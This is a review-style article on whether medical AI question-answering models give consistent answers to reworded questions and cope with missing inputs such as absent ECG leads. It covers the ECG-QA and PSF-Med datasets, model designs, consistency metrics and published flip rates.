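# Robustness of medical AI question-answering to reworded questions and missing inputs

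## ECGs, clinical questions and the models that answer them

Medical question-answering models are AI systems that take a clinical question, usually with evidence about a patient, and write an answer. The evidence may be a case description, a scan or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Researchers mostly score these models on accuracy, the share of questions they get right, rather than on robustness. A robust model gives the same answer to a reworded question and responds sensibly when part of the evidence is missing. ECGs are useful for studying both because a standard recording has twelve channels that a tester can remove one at a time.

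### What an ECG records

With each heartbeat, a wave of electrical activation spreads through the heart muscle, and electrodes on the skin detect the voltages it produces. Activation moving towards an electrode pushes the ECG trace up, and activation moving away pulls it down (StatPearls, 2026). The first of the three main waves in each beat is the P wave, which comes from the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a sharp spike, comes from the ventricles below them, and the T wave follows as the ventricles recover. Doctors read the shapes of these waves and the gaps between them. Cascino and Shea's *Electrocardiography* gives the normal delay from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex as 0.10 to 0.20 seconds. A longer delay defines first-degree atrioventricular block, a slowing of the signal between the atria and the ventricles.

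A standard ECG shows all this in twelve leads. LibreTexts' *Electrocardiogram (ECG)* describes a lead as an electrical viewpoint of the heart, so the word does not mean a wire here. The machine calculates the twelve leads from ten electrodes. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) use electrodes on the arms and left leg and cover the vertical plane of the body. The six chest leads (V1 to V6) use a row of electrodes from the breastbone round to the left armpit and cover the horizontal plane. Damage to one region of the heart may show clearly in a few leads and hardly at all in the rest, so doctors want all twelve.

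A full twelve-lead ECG is not always available. Some monitors use only three or five leads. Smartwatches and other consumer devices also record ECGs, and Cascino and Shea describe adhesive chest patches that record the heart's rhythm for up to two weeks. These devices are good at catching an irregular rhythm that comes and goes, but they do not record all twelve leads.

Electrodes also come loose, or make poor contact through hair or sweat. The effect depends on which electrode it is. Each chest lead has its own, so a loose one spoils a single trace. The arm and leg electrodes are used for the limb leads, and the machine also averages their signals to get the reference point for every chest lead. A loose right-arm electrode therefore disturbs eleven of the twelve leads, all except III, which runs between the left arm and the left leg.

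Sometimes a copy of an ECG is missing part of the original recording. Han, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, point out that clinics in poorer areas often have machines that cannot export the signal, which leaves only a picture of the traces. A photograph that cuts off the edge of the sheet loses the leads printed there.

### Text cases, images and ECGs

The three main kinds of medical question-answering use text, images and ECGs. The best-known text dataset is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. In image question-answering, the model receives an image, such as a chest X-ray, and a question about it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) published *ECG-QA*, which they believed was the first dataset to pair ECGs with questions,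 after others had built datasets on X-rays, clinical notes and tables of hospital records.

In a text case, the question's wording and the evidence share a paragraph, so someone who rewords the case may change a clinical fact by accident. An X-ray or an ECG reaches the model as a separate input, so the tester can reword the question without changing the evidence, or change the evidence without rewording the question. Inputs can also be missing in different ways. A text case might lack a laboratory result, and an X-ray question might arrive with no X-ray attached. An ECG can be absent altogether or lack only one of its twelve leads, which is harder for a model to detect.

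### The ECG-QA dataset

Much of the research on ECG questions uses ECG-QA. Oh and colleagues built it on PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs with cardiologists' annotations. They kept 16,054 ten-second recordings that a cardiologist had validated and split them by patient, so that no patient's ECGs appear in both the training and test data.

They then wrote 70 question templates, each a sentence with a gap for a finding, a lead or a measurement. A specialist in emergency and critical care checked the templates for clinical usefulness. The team filled the gaps and paired each question with suitable recordings, which produced about 414,000 question-and-answer samples.

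The questions take three forms. Yes/no questions ask whether a finding is present, for example "Does this ECG show 1st degree av block?" Choice questions offer two candidates, as in "Which noise does this ECG show, baseline drift or static noise?", and the right answer can be one of them, both or neither. Open questions offer no candidates, as in "What direction is this ECG deviated to?", which asks for the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction in which activation spreads. Of the 70 templates, 28 compare two ECGs, but several later studies use only the questions about a single ECG.

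Yes/no questions in ECG-QA have a third possible answer, "not sure". It applies where the original annotation marked a diagnosis as uncertain, so it reflects a cardiologist's doubt about a complete recording rather than missing data. None of the dataset's 103 possible answers means that the recording lacks the lead in question. A second version of the dataset draws on a larger hospital collection, MIMIC-IV-ECG, from which the team excluded recordings with missing values, according to the *ECG-QA* repository. Anyone who wants to test missing leads on ECG-QA has to remove the leads and then decide what the right answers have become. Another weakness of the larger version is that its labels come from the ECG machines' automatic statements, and no cardiologist has validated them.

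To vary the wording, Oh and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for 20 paraphrases of each template, which had to keep the gap and entail the original sentence. They checked the results by hand, discarding paraphrases that strayed too far and correcting any that had changed the medical term. For each template, they then randomly picked ten of the remaining paraphrases, seven for training and validation and three for the test set, so a model trained on ECG-QA is tested on wordings it has not seen.

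In a strict test of rewording, though, a paraphrase must have the same correct answer as the original question for every possible patient, and some of these paraphrases do not. One template asks whether an ECG shows a given stage of infarction (a heart attack), and one of its paraphrases asks whether there is "any possibility" of that stage. On a doubtful tracing, the correct answer could be no to the original and yes to the paraphrase, so a model that changed its answer would be reading the question correctly.

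The repository supplies the samples in two versions, one with the template's own wording and one with a single paraphrase chosen at random, so a tester who wants five wordings of one question about one ECG has to generate the others from the published list.

### Inside an ECG-language model

An ECG-language model takes an ECG and a written question and produces a written answer. Most have three parts: an encoder that turns the recording into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those lists into a form the language model can accept, and the language model, which writes the answer. *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example in enough detail to trace how it processes a recording.

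The model receives five seconds of a twelve-lead ECG at 500 measurements per second, or 2,500 voltages per lead. The encoder cuts each lead into 25 pieces of 100 voltages, making 300 pieces in all. Each piece covers a fifth of a second, one large square on ordinary ECG paper. The encoder then computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece that depends on that piece and the others around it.

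The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each of the 300 vectors into the language model's input space. A language model processes text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The projected ECG vectors can be included in that sequence as extra tokens.

The language model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta. Its input is a fixed instruction to act as a cardiology assistant, then the 300 ECG vectors, then the question. It writes the answer one token at a time. For a recording *x*, encoder *f* and projector *g*, the ECG vectors are *z* = *g*(*f*(*x*)). The model computes the probability of each possible next token given the question *q*, the ECG vectors *z* and the answer so far: p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, q, z).

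In the formula, the question *q* appears only in the last step, and *z* does not depend on it. The language model therefore receives the same 300 vectors for two paraphrases of a question about the same ECG. If the answers differ, the difference arose inside the language model, or from chance if the software picks tokens at random. For the first 1,500 training steps, Selivanov and colleagues adjusted only the projector, partly to reduce the risk that the language model would learn to answer from its prior knowledge of medical prose and ignore the ECG.

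Other designs use the question earlier. In *LEAP-LLM*, Agarwal, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which parts of the ECG to extract, reasoning that a question about rhythm and a question about a heart attack need different evidence. The question therefore influences both the extraction and the language model. This produces a more focused summary of the recording, but a change of wording could alter what the language model receives about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant words can affect the extraction, and they try to limit this by condensing every question, whatever its length, into a fixed number of vectors.

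Another approach drops the encoder and writes the ECG out as symbols that the language model processes like text, but the recordings are long. Even at only 100 measurements per second, a ten-second, twelve-lead recording contains 12,000 voltages (*Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models*, 2026). Han and colleagues compressed the symbols but still had to cut them so that they and the text fit within 1,024 tokens. In such a set-up, a longer question can push out part of the recording, so rewording a question can itself create a missing input.

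A missing lead changes the input to the encoder, which expects twelve rows of numbers, so the empty row has to be filled. Zeros are a common choice and produce a flat line. In ECG-LLM, that flat line would become 25 of the 300 pieces, and because the encoder relates the pieces to one another, the vectors for the other eleven leads would change too. LEAP-LLM encodes each lead separately, so the flat line affects only that lead's encoding until a later stage compares the leads moment by moment.

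The ECG-LLM encoder has had some training on incomplete input. In the first phase, the researchers hid three-quarters of the pieces, and the system learned to reconstruct them from the rest. This may not help it handle flat lines, because a hidden piece never reaches the encoder, whereas a flat line does and looks like a real measurement of zero volts.

Selivanov and colleagues also tested their model without an ECG, and it returned a request for the trace instead of a diagnosis. When they replaced the ECG with random noise, the model's answers were no longer clinically coherent. They report this as a qualitative check, without counts, and an ECG that is missing entirely is much easier to notice than a single missing lead.

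On the PTB-XL version of ECG-QA, the model got 77% of yes/no questions, 68% of choice questions and 38% of open questions exactly right. Always giving the most common answer for each question type would score 68%, 31% and 23%, respectively. On yes/no questions, the model, with access to the recording, therefore scores nine percentage points higher than a fixed reply.

### One patient, two wordings, one lead fewer

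Suppose a patient's ECG has inverted T waves in lead V4, meaning that they point down instead of up as they normally would. This can be a sign of a past or current heart attack. One doctor asks the model, "Does this ECG show symptoms of inverted T-waves in lead V4?" Another doctor asks about the same recording, "Is there evidence of inverted T-waves in lead V4 on this ECG?" The right answer to both questions is yes. If the model answers yes to one and no to the other, that is a flip, and the flip rate measures how often this happens.

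If the V4 electrode comes off, its lead appears as a flat line. The patient's heart is the same, but the data no longer contain what both doctors asked about. The model should report that the recording does not settle the question, because answering "no" would treat missing data as a healthy finding. If the doctor had asked for the heart rate instead, the answer should be the same as before the electrode came off, since any of the other eleven leads would show it.

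A model can pass the rewording test and fail the missing-input test. One that answered yes to every question about T waves would never change its answer when a question was reworded, but it would keep answering yes after lead V4 was removed from the ECG.

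## When two wordings ask the same question, and how consistency is measured

The two questions about lead V4 make a fair test because they have the same correct answer for every ECG. Every paraphrase must meet this standard. If *a*(*q*, *x*) is the correct answer to question *q* given patient data *x*, then *p* is a paraphrase of *q* when *a*(*p*, *x*) = *a*(*q*, *x*) for every *x*.

Two yes/no questions ask the same thing if a yes to either one guarantees a yes to the other, which is called two-way entailment. Entailment in one direction is not enough. For example, a yes to "Does this ECG show inverted T waves in lead V4?" guarantees a yes to "Does this ECG show inverted T waves?", but an ECG with inverted T waves only in lead III gets a no to the first question and a yes to the second. The ChatGPT prompt that Oh and colleagues used for ECG-QA required only one direction, so they had to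 catch questions that had become too narrow by checking manually. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) required both directions for *PSF-Med*, a collection of reworded chest X-ray questions.

### Hard cases

PSF-Med treats "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as synonyms. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse, and "collapsed lung" is its everyday name. But a lung can also collapse because of a blocked airway, which is a form of atelectasis, and another PSF-Med example pairs "Does this show atelectasis?" with "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" If a patient's lung has collapsed because of a blocked airway and there is no pneumothorax, the answer to the pneumothorax question is no, but someone who takes "collapsed lung" literally would answer yes to the other wording. The two wordings ask the same question only if everyone takes "collapsed lung"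 in its everyday sense.

Whether "Is there X?" means the same as "Is there any sign of X?" depends on X. An inverted T wave is a shape on the trace, so the two questions mean the same thing. But doctors infer a heart attack, partly from signs that other conditions can also produce. Inflammation of the sac around the heart, for example, can raise the same part of the trace as a heart attack. A careful doctor could see a sign of a heart attack on such an ECG without concluding that there was one. Sadanandan and Behzadan count adding "any sign of" as a change that preserves meaning, which is reasonable for most images but doubtful for borderline ones.

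"Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" are not paraphrases, so a model that answers no to one and yes to the other may be right both times. Radiologists generally call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to three centimetres across and a mass if it is larger. The word "could" also makes the second question about a possibility rather than a fact.

Lay wordings vary in how well they match the professional ones. *PSF-Med* includes both "Is cardiomegaly present?" and "Big heart?", which is a blunt but fair version. A related study, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs "pulmonary nodules" with "lumps in the lungs", which is also close. It also pairs "Is there evidence of mass?" with "Can you see a tumor?", which is riskier because a mass can be an abscess and many patients understand "tumor" to mean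 cancer.

Longer rewrites can add new facts. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a model rewrite exam questions in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an internet user. One question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note version. In the patient version, the person asking has a father with the condition. That detail doesn't change the answer here, but it could in a question where age or sex mattered.

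Negating a question should change the answer. If a model answers yes to both "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is a pneumothorax absent?", its answers contradict each other. "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" is harder to score, because swapping yes and no doesn't always give the right answer. On a clear image, its answer is the opposite of the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" On a doubtful image, the answer is no, and a cautious reader might also answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" The filter for PSF-Med rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation, and Sadanandan and Behzadan moved them to a separate set.

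### Who decides that two questions are equivalent

Clinicians are the natural judges of whether two wordings ask the same question, but their time is expensive, so they usually check only a sample. SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven reports that clinicians audited 1,200 of the roughly 93,000 pairs in its PSF-Med benchmark. Clinicians may also approve pairs too readily. If "mass" and "tumor" would lead to the same next scan, a busy doctor may accept the two wordings as equivalent even though the right answers differ for some patients.

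For the rest, researchers mostly use a language model as the judge. GPT-5-mini judged every pair in PSF-Med, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) filtered paraphrases of general-knowledge and mathematics questions in several steps. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded those that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the remaining ones, and a smaller model trained to recognise entailment checked whether the original and the paraphrase each entailed the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and reached 92–98% agreement, depending on the dataset. The entailment check is useful because a model that judges its own paraphrases may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them.

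Two judges can agree on more than 90% of pairs by chance if both approve nearly all of them. For example, two judges who each approved 95% of pairs at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two judges that Mishra and colleagues first used to grade their rewrites gave the same verdict more than 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31 to 0.49. In a later round, they compared GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3 as judges on 300 rewrites that were supposed to keep a wrong answer wrong. At the same pass mark, GPT-5 Nano rejected 40% of the rewrites and Grok 4.3 rejected one. The rewriting model also corrected wrong answers unless the prompt included an example in which a wrong answer stayed wrong.

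Errors in the paraphrases matter because they are often at least as common as flips. If 8% of pairs are not true paraphrases and 5% of answers flip, the bad pairs could account for every flip. One remedy is to recount the flips under a stricter definition of a paraphrase. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, did this for a fine-tuned chest X-ray model on 861 questions with 4,251 rewordings. With all rewordings included, 114 questions (13.2%) had at least one flip. They then dropped the rewordings that a set of rules had labelled as reversing the question or changing its type (such as from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?"). With the remaining 3,394 rewordings, 104 questions (12.1%) still had a flip, so faulty pairs of this kind explain few of the flips.

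The same numbers may also mean that the model often failed to notice when a rewording reversed the answer. If the 857 dropped rewordings did call for a different answer, a model that understood them should have changed its answer on most of them, and removing them should have shifted the count by far more than ten questions. The rules also do not prove that the remaining rewordings are equivalent, since clinicians had individually reviewed a rewording for only 28 of the 861 questions.

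### Tests that change more than the wording

Robustness tests often mix rewording with changes to the task. In its account of robustness testing, *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) puts rephrased symptoms, spelling mistakes and inserted clauses under one heading. These changes need separate scores because the right response to each can differ.

Adding a fact to a question leaves the correct answer unchanged only if the fact is irrelevant, and judging that takes medical knowledge. For example, a programmer might think it irrelevant that a patient takes digoxin, but a cardiologist would know that this heart drug alters the ECG. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, study this kind of user-supplied clinical information, which is a different problem from wording. MIT CSAIL's *The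 MedPerturb Dataset* contains 800 case descriptions with changes to the patient's gender, the writing style or the viewpoint. Only the style changes might count as paraphrases, since a different gender can rightly lead to a different diagnosis.

False statements test whether a model gives in to pressure. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "flip rate" as the share of correct answers that a model abandons after a user disputes them or produces a forged document. For one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the rate was 86.5% when the user merely insisted. This flip rate is not comparable to a flip rate under rewording, because the user has supplied new, false evidence.

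Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question changes the letter beside the correct diagnosis but not the case or the diagnosis itself, so the tester has to compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. A model that chooses a different option after a shuffle is biased toward certain positions, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle a new wording.

### Five measures of consistency

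Suppose a test has *N* questions, each with *k* paraphrases. Let mᵢⱼ be the model's answer to wording *j* of question *i*, where *j* = 0 is the original and *j* = 1 to *k* are the paraphrases. Let aᵢ be the correct answer to question *i*. I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In the symmetric measure, dᵢ is the number of pairs of wordings of question *i* to which the model gave different answers.

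The last two columns of the table show one question with four paraphrases, and the right answer to all five wordings is yes. In case A, the model answers no to one paraphrase and yes to the original and the other three paraphrases. In case B, it answers no to the original and yes to all four paraphrases.

| Measure | Formula (Σⱼ runs over the paraphrases) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change | Σᵢ Σⱼ I(mᵢⱼ = aᵢ) / (N·k) − Σᵢ I(mᵢ₀ = aᵢ) / N | −25 points | +100 points |
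| Per-paraphrase flip rate | Σᵢ Σⱼ I(mᵢⱼ ≠ mᵢ₀) / (N·k) | 25% | 100% |
| Any-paraphrase flip rate | Σᵢ I(mᵢⱼ ≠ mᵢ₀ for at least one paraphrase) / N | 100% | 100% |
| Symmetric pairwise disagreement | Σᵢ dᵢ / (N·k(k + 1)/2) | 40% | 40% |
| Worst-wording accuracy | Σᵢ I(mᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every wording, original included) / N | 0% | 0% |

In both cases, one wording out of five gets a different answer from the rest, but the per-paraphrase flip rate is four times as high in case B because that rate uses the original as the reference. Symmetric disagreement treats all the wordings alike. In practice the choice may matter little. On 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that a symmetric rate correlated strongly with their any-paraphrase rate (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order. They kept the original as the reference because a hospital protocol may well specify one standard wording.

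Accuracy change is the easiest measure to report but the most likely to mislead, because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, each in its original wording and in one paraphrase, and gets 800 right in the original wording. On the paraphrases, 60 answers go from right to wrong and another 60 go from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the accuracy change is zero, but 120 answers (12%) have flipped. The model answers only 740 questions correctly in both wordings, so its worst-wording accuracy is 74%.

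Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on both, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which counted as different results because the team graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

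The per-pair and per-question flip rates can also differ widely for the same model. If each paraphrase has a 5% chance of flipping the answer and the four paraphrases of a question are independent, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With ten paraphrases, it would be 40%. Rates of 5% in one study and 18.5% in another may therefore describe identical behaviour, so studies need to report the denominator and the number of paraphrases with each flip rate. SAIL Lab's leaderboard for PSF-Med labels its flip rate as per pair.

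Some questions flip more easily than others, so flips are not independent. If the same 5% of questions flipped on every paraphrase, the any-paraphrase rate would stay at 5% however many paraphrases the tester added. Results for MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, fall between this case and full independence. Sadanandan and Behzadan report a per-pair rate of 4.8% on one set of X-rays. If flips were independent, the any-paraphrase rate would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8% for questions with three, four and five paraphrases. The observed rates were 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2%.

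### Repeated questions and unclear answers

Language models often pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can change even when the wording does not. To measure this noise floor, a tester should ask the identical question twice and count how often the answers differ. If a model answers yes with 90% probability regardless of wording, its two answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Its flip rate on paraphrases would also be 18%, even though the paraphrasing had no effect.

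Testers can avoid most of this noise by setting the model to always choose the most probable token, as Faghih and colleagues did. SAIL Lab's leaderboard accepts either that setting or the vendor's defaults. Results at default settings are hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers vary when the same wording is repeated. For each question, MIT CSAIL collected three readings from each of four models and three from clinicians, so readers can compare a model's inconsistency with disagreement among clinicians reading the same text.

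Consistency scores also depend on how a study treats answers that are neither yes nor no. In PSF-Med, software searches each response for words such as "present" or "absent" and drops responses it cannot classify. These made up 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, depending on the model, and included refusals and hedges such as "cannot determine". Dropping them simplifies the calculation, but it leaves out cases where a model answers yes to one wording and declines to answer another, which a clinician would want to know about. Faghih and colleagues count such changes by including a "not attempted" category.

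In *Predictive Entropy*, Sadanandan and Behzadan avoid parsing. They compare the scores the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its first token and take the higher-scoring word as the answer. Every question then gets an answer, but the model has no way to abstain. Because a model that always says yes never changes its answer, SAIL Lab leaves a result out of a model's average if the model said yes to more than 98% of the original questions.

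### MedGPTEval, an early scheme

Written answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with Chinese medical dialogues in *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*. They reworded patients' opening questions to keep the meaning (data set A), change it (B), or add errors in punctuation (C), grammar (D) or spelling (E). They then measured the shares of the chatbots' new answers that kept the original answer's meaning (R1), changed but remained medically sound (R2), or changed and contained a medical error (R3).

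On data set A, the one closest to true paraphrases, ChatGPT scored 15% for R1, 65% for R2 and 20% for R3. Baidu's ERNIE Bot scored 10%, 85% and 5%, and Doctor PuJiang, the research group's own medical chatbot, scored 15%, 80% and 5%. All three changed the content of at least 85% of their answers. Two sound replies to a worried patient can easily stress different things, so this is less troubling than a flip rate of the same size would be. The more serious finding is that 20% of ChatGPT's answers changed and were medically wrong.

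The rest of the scheme is harder to defend. Xu and colleagues count a high R1 as a strength even on data set B, where the question's meaning has changed and a good answer often should change too. They also had no noise floor. ChatGPT kept its meaning in 0% of cases after punctuation errors and 30% after grammar errors, although a misplaced comma surely disturbs a question less. Chance is a likely explanation, especially as every percentage in their results is a multiple of five, which suggests small samples. The scores also depend on doctors' judgement, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge can introduce bias. Even so, their split between R2 and R3 addresses whether a changed answer would have mattered to the patient, which a plain flip rate cannot do.

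## How often rewording changes a model's answer

Much of the evidence on images comes from PSF-Med, a collection of questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The revised version (April 2026) has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases, or about 3.5 per question. Four in five questions ask whether a finding is present, and most of the others ask where it is. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested nine models on PSF-Med and report flip rates from about 3% to 37%.

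Each model received an X-ray with the original question, then the same X-ray with each of GPT-4's paraphrases. The models always chose the most probable token, so chance had little effect on whether their answers changed. In the first version of the collection (February 2026), software kept a pair of questions only if a medical language model scored their similarity in meaning above 0.90. This filter is weak because, as Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. For the revised version, Sadanandan and Behzadan added GPT-5-mini as a judge, and the Boston part of the collection shrank from 4,998 questions to 3,266.

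### Per question or per paraphrase

The paper is inconsistent about what its 3% to 37% range measures. Its formula counts a question as a flip if any paraphrase changes the answer, but its main results table labels the rates as per paraphrase. For MedGemma-4B on the Boston X-rays, the answer changed for 4.8% of paraphrases, the figure given above, and for 15.6% of questions. The table's label is probably right, because SAIL Lab's leaderboard for the same benchmark also counts each paraphrase separately.

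The appendix contains a table with much higher rates:

| Model | Valencia X-rays | Boston X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 15.6% |
| CheXagent | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2% | 35.9% |
| RadFM | 58.0% | 55.1% |

These figures seem to be left over from the February version. The appendix also breaks down MedGemma-4B's flips on 4,998 Boston questions, the February total, by the number of paraphrases per question. The weighted average is 15.5%, almost exactly the model's rate in the table, so the table must count questions with at least one flip.

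The revised results also reverse the order of two models. In the main table, MedGemma-27B flips more often than MedGemma-4B. In the appendix, it flips about half as often on the Boston X-rays and less than a quarter as often on the Valencia ones. The appendix doesn't explain the reversal. A switch from counting questions to counting paraphrases could cause it, but only if the larger model's flips were unusually concentrated within certain questions. To exceed MedGemma-4B's 4.8% on the Boston X-rays, MedGemma-27B would have to change its answer on about 60% of the paraphrases of each question where it flips at all, compared with about 30% for MedGemma-4B. The stricter filter and the added Vietnamese X-rays are other possible causes. PSF-Med no longer clearly supports Sadanandan and Behzadan's February conclusion that larger models in the same family are more stable.

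### Which rewordings cause the most flips

In both versions, the kind of rewording matters a great deal. The appendix gives these flip rates:

| Kind of rewording | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| More or less specific terms | 7.2% |
| Synonyms | 7.7% |
| Different sentence structure | 8.3% |
| Words of scope, such as "any" or "significant" | 10.4% |
| Presence/absence framing | 39.4% |

In the main text, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that synonyms changed models' answers least often (6–8%) and presence/absence framing changed them most often (25–35%). Presence/absence framing means turning "Is there X?" into "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" They found the same lowest and highest categories in all six models in the February version of the paper.

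That top figure is the least reliable of the five, because pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Is there any sign of X?" are not always paraphrases. The ranking also predates screening by the GPT-5-mini judge, which rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. If those rewordings made up much of the presence/absence group, many of the "flips" were correct responses to a changed question. The paper's counts do not show how much the groups overlap. The appendix lists 16,714 "negation pattern" paraphrases that the judge accepted. If the judge had rejected 93.3% of that group, the group would have started with about 250,000 paraphrases, far more than the whole collection.

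Formality also influences the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips by MedGemma-4B and noticed that the model tended to say yes to casual questions and no to formal ones. For example, it answered yes to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" but no when asked whether there was evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette. In two of their five published examples, however, the model said yes only to the more formal wording.

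To test whether formality was a cause, researchers looked inside the model and found a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, that was strong for formal questions and weak for casual ones. Its activation was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it did not simply track the word "evidence". Removing the feature's change between the two wordings restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases and, on average, moved the model's preference between yes and no 45% of the way back. Formality therefore explains only part of these flips in this one model.

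The questions on which rewording changes a model's answer mostly differ from model to model. The average correlation between two models' answer changes was only 0.07, so a small group of badly written or ambiguous questions cannot account for most of the changes. For the same reason, a hospital cannot test one model to find out which questions another model will answer differently when they are reworded.

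### Exam questions in other words

Alkaeed and colleagues ran the most careful rewording test on text cases. They took 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a set of diagnostic questions, and generated ten rewordings of each. They kept a rewording only if it and the original entailed each other, then had a language model judge the pairs and a clinical expert audit them. They tested 16 open models, chosen to compare medical models with general ones of the same family and size.

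Medical training made no consistent difference to how stable a model's answers were. Some medical models were among the most stable, but so were some general models. A model's confidence could stay steady while its answer changed, and many models were very confident even though their answers were unstable or often wrong. A doctor therefore cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to tell which answers would stay the same if the question were reworded.

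An earlier test by the same lead researcher is much less informative. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) altered 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and gave them to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models. The main score fell from 98–99% on the original questions to about 96% after vocabulary changes and 93–95% after changes to sentence structure. Alkaeed defines this score as the share of valid responses but later calls it accuracy. It can hardly be accuracy, since MedGemma-4B, a newer model with medical training, got only 47.6% of MedMCQA questions right in another study. The score may mostly measure whether a model gave a usable reply.

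Another problem is that some of the rewordings can change a question's meaning. One of the synonym pairs replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The procedure for changing sentence structure also swaps in related medical terms, which may not mean the same thing as the originals. Alkaeed concludes that models "often break down" when sentences change order, but a fall of four to six points on 100 questions does not show that.

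### Everyday words and false claims

Patients rarely use textbook terms, so Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a consumer health vocabulary. They tested Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano on 100 items from each of three datasets: MedQA, research questions from PubMedQA, and tweets that the models had to classify by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines. In a separate test, they kept the original wording and added a false health claim with a warning that the evidence did not support it.

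| Model | Original accuracy | Everyday words | Added false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.7% | 68.0% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 55.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 66.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |

Zhao and Yang report that using everyday words lowered scores by 1.4 points on average, while adding false claims lowered them by 7.2 points and changed 9–38% of answers. These changed answers are not flips, because the claims add content to the questions.

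The small effect of everyday words is reassuring but not conclusive. GPT-4.1-Nano's overall accuracy looks unchanged only because it lost two points on PubMedQA and gained one on each of the other datasets. More answers may have changed than these differences show. The samples are also small. Zhao and Yang state that the confidence intervals for the original questions and the false claims do not overlap, but their results show this only for Mistral-7B.

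In one MedQA case, the substitution changed the names of blood tests, and both Llama and Mistral switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Zhao and Yang suggest that the names in the question no longer matched those in the answer options. If so, the rewording made the question harder to follow as well as less technical.

### Changes around the question

Some of the highest rates of changed answers in this field come from tests that reorder the answer options without rewording the question. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The model changed its choice 59.1% of the time when they shuffled the options, and 72.9% of the time when they moved every option along by a fixed number of places. A model that chose purely by position would change its choice every time after such a shift, so MedGemma behaved more like that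 than like a model that chose by the options' content.

Changing the instructions in the prompt also changes a model's answers. MedGemma-4B got 47.6% of questions right when asked for a direct answer and 41.9% when told to reason step by step first. The step-by-step instruction turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, so at least 30% of the answers changed even though accuracy fell by only 5.7 points. Adding three worked examples to the direct prompt cut accuracy to 35.7%. A hospital's software usually keeps these instructions the same, while the doctor's wording varies from one question to the next. A model could pass a paraphrase test under one set of instructions and behave differently after a software update changed them.

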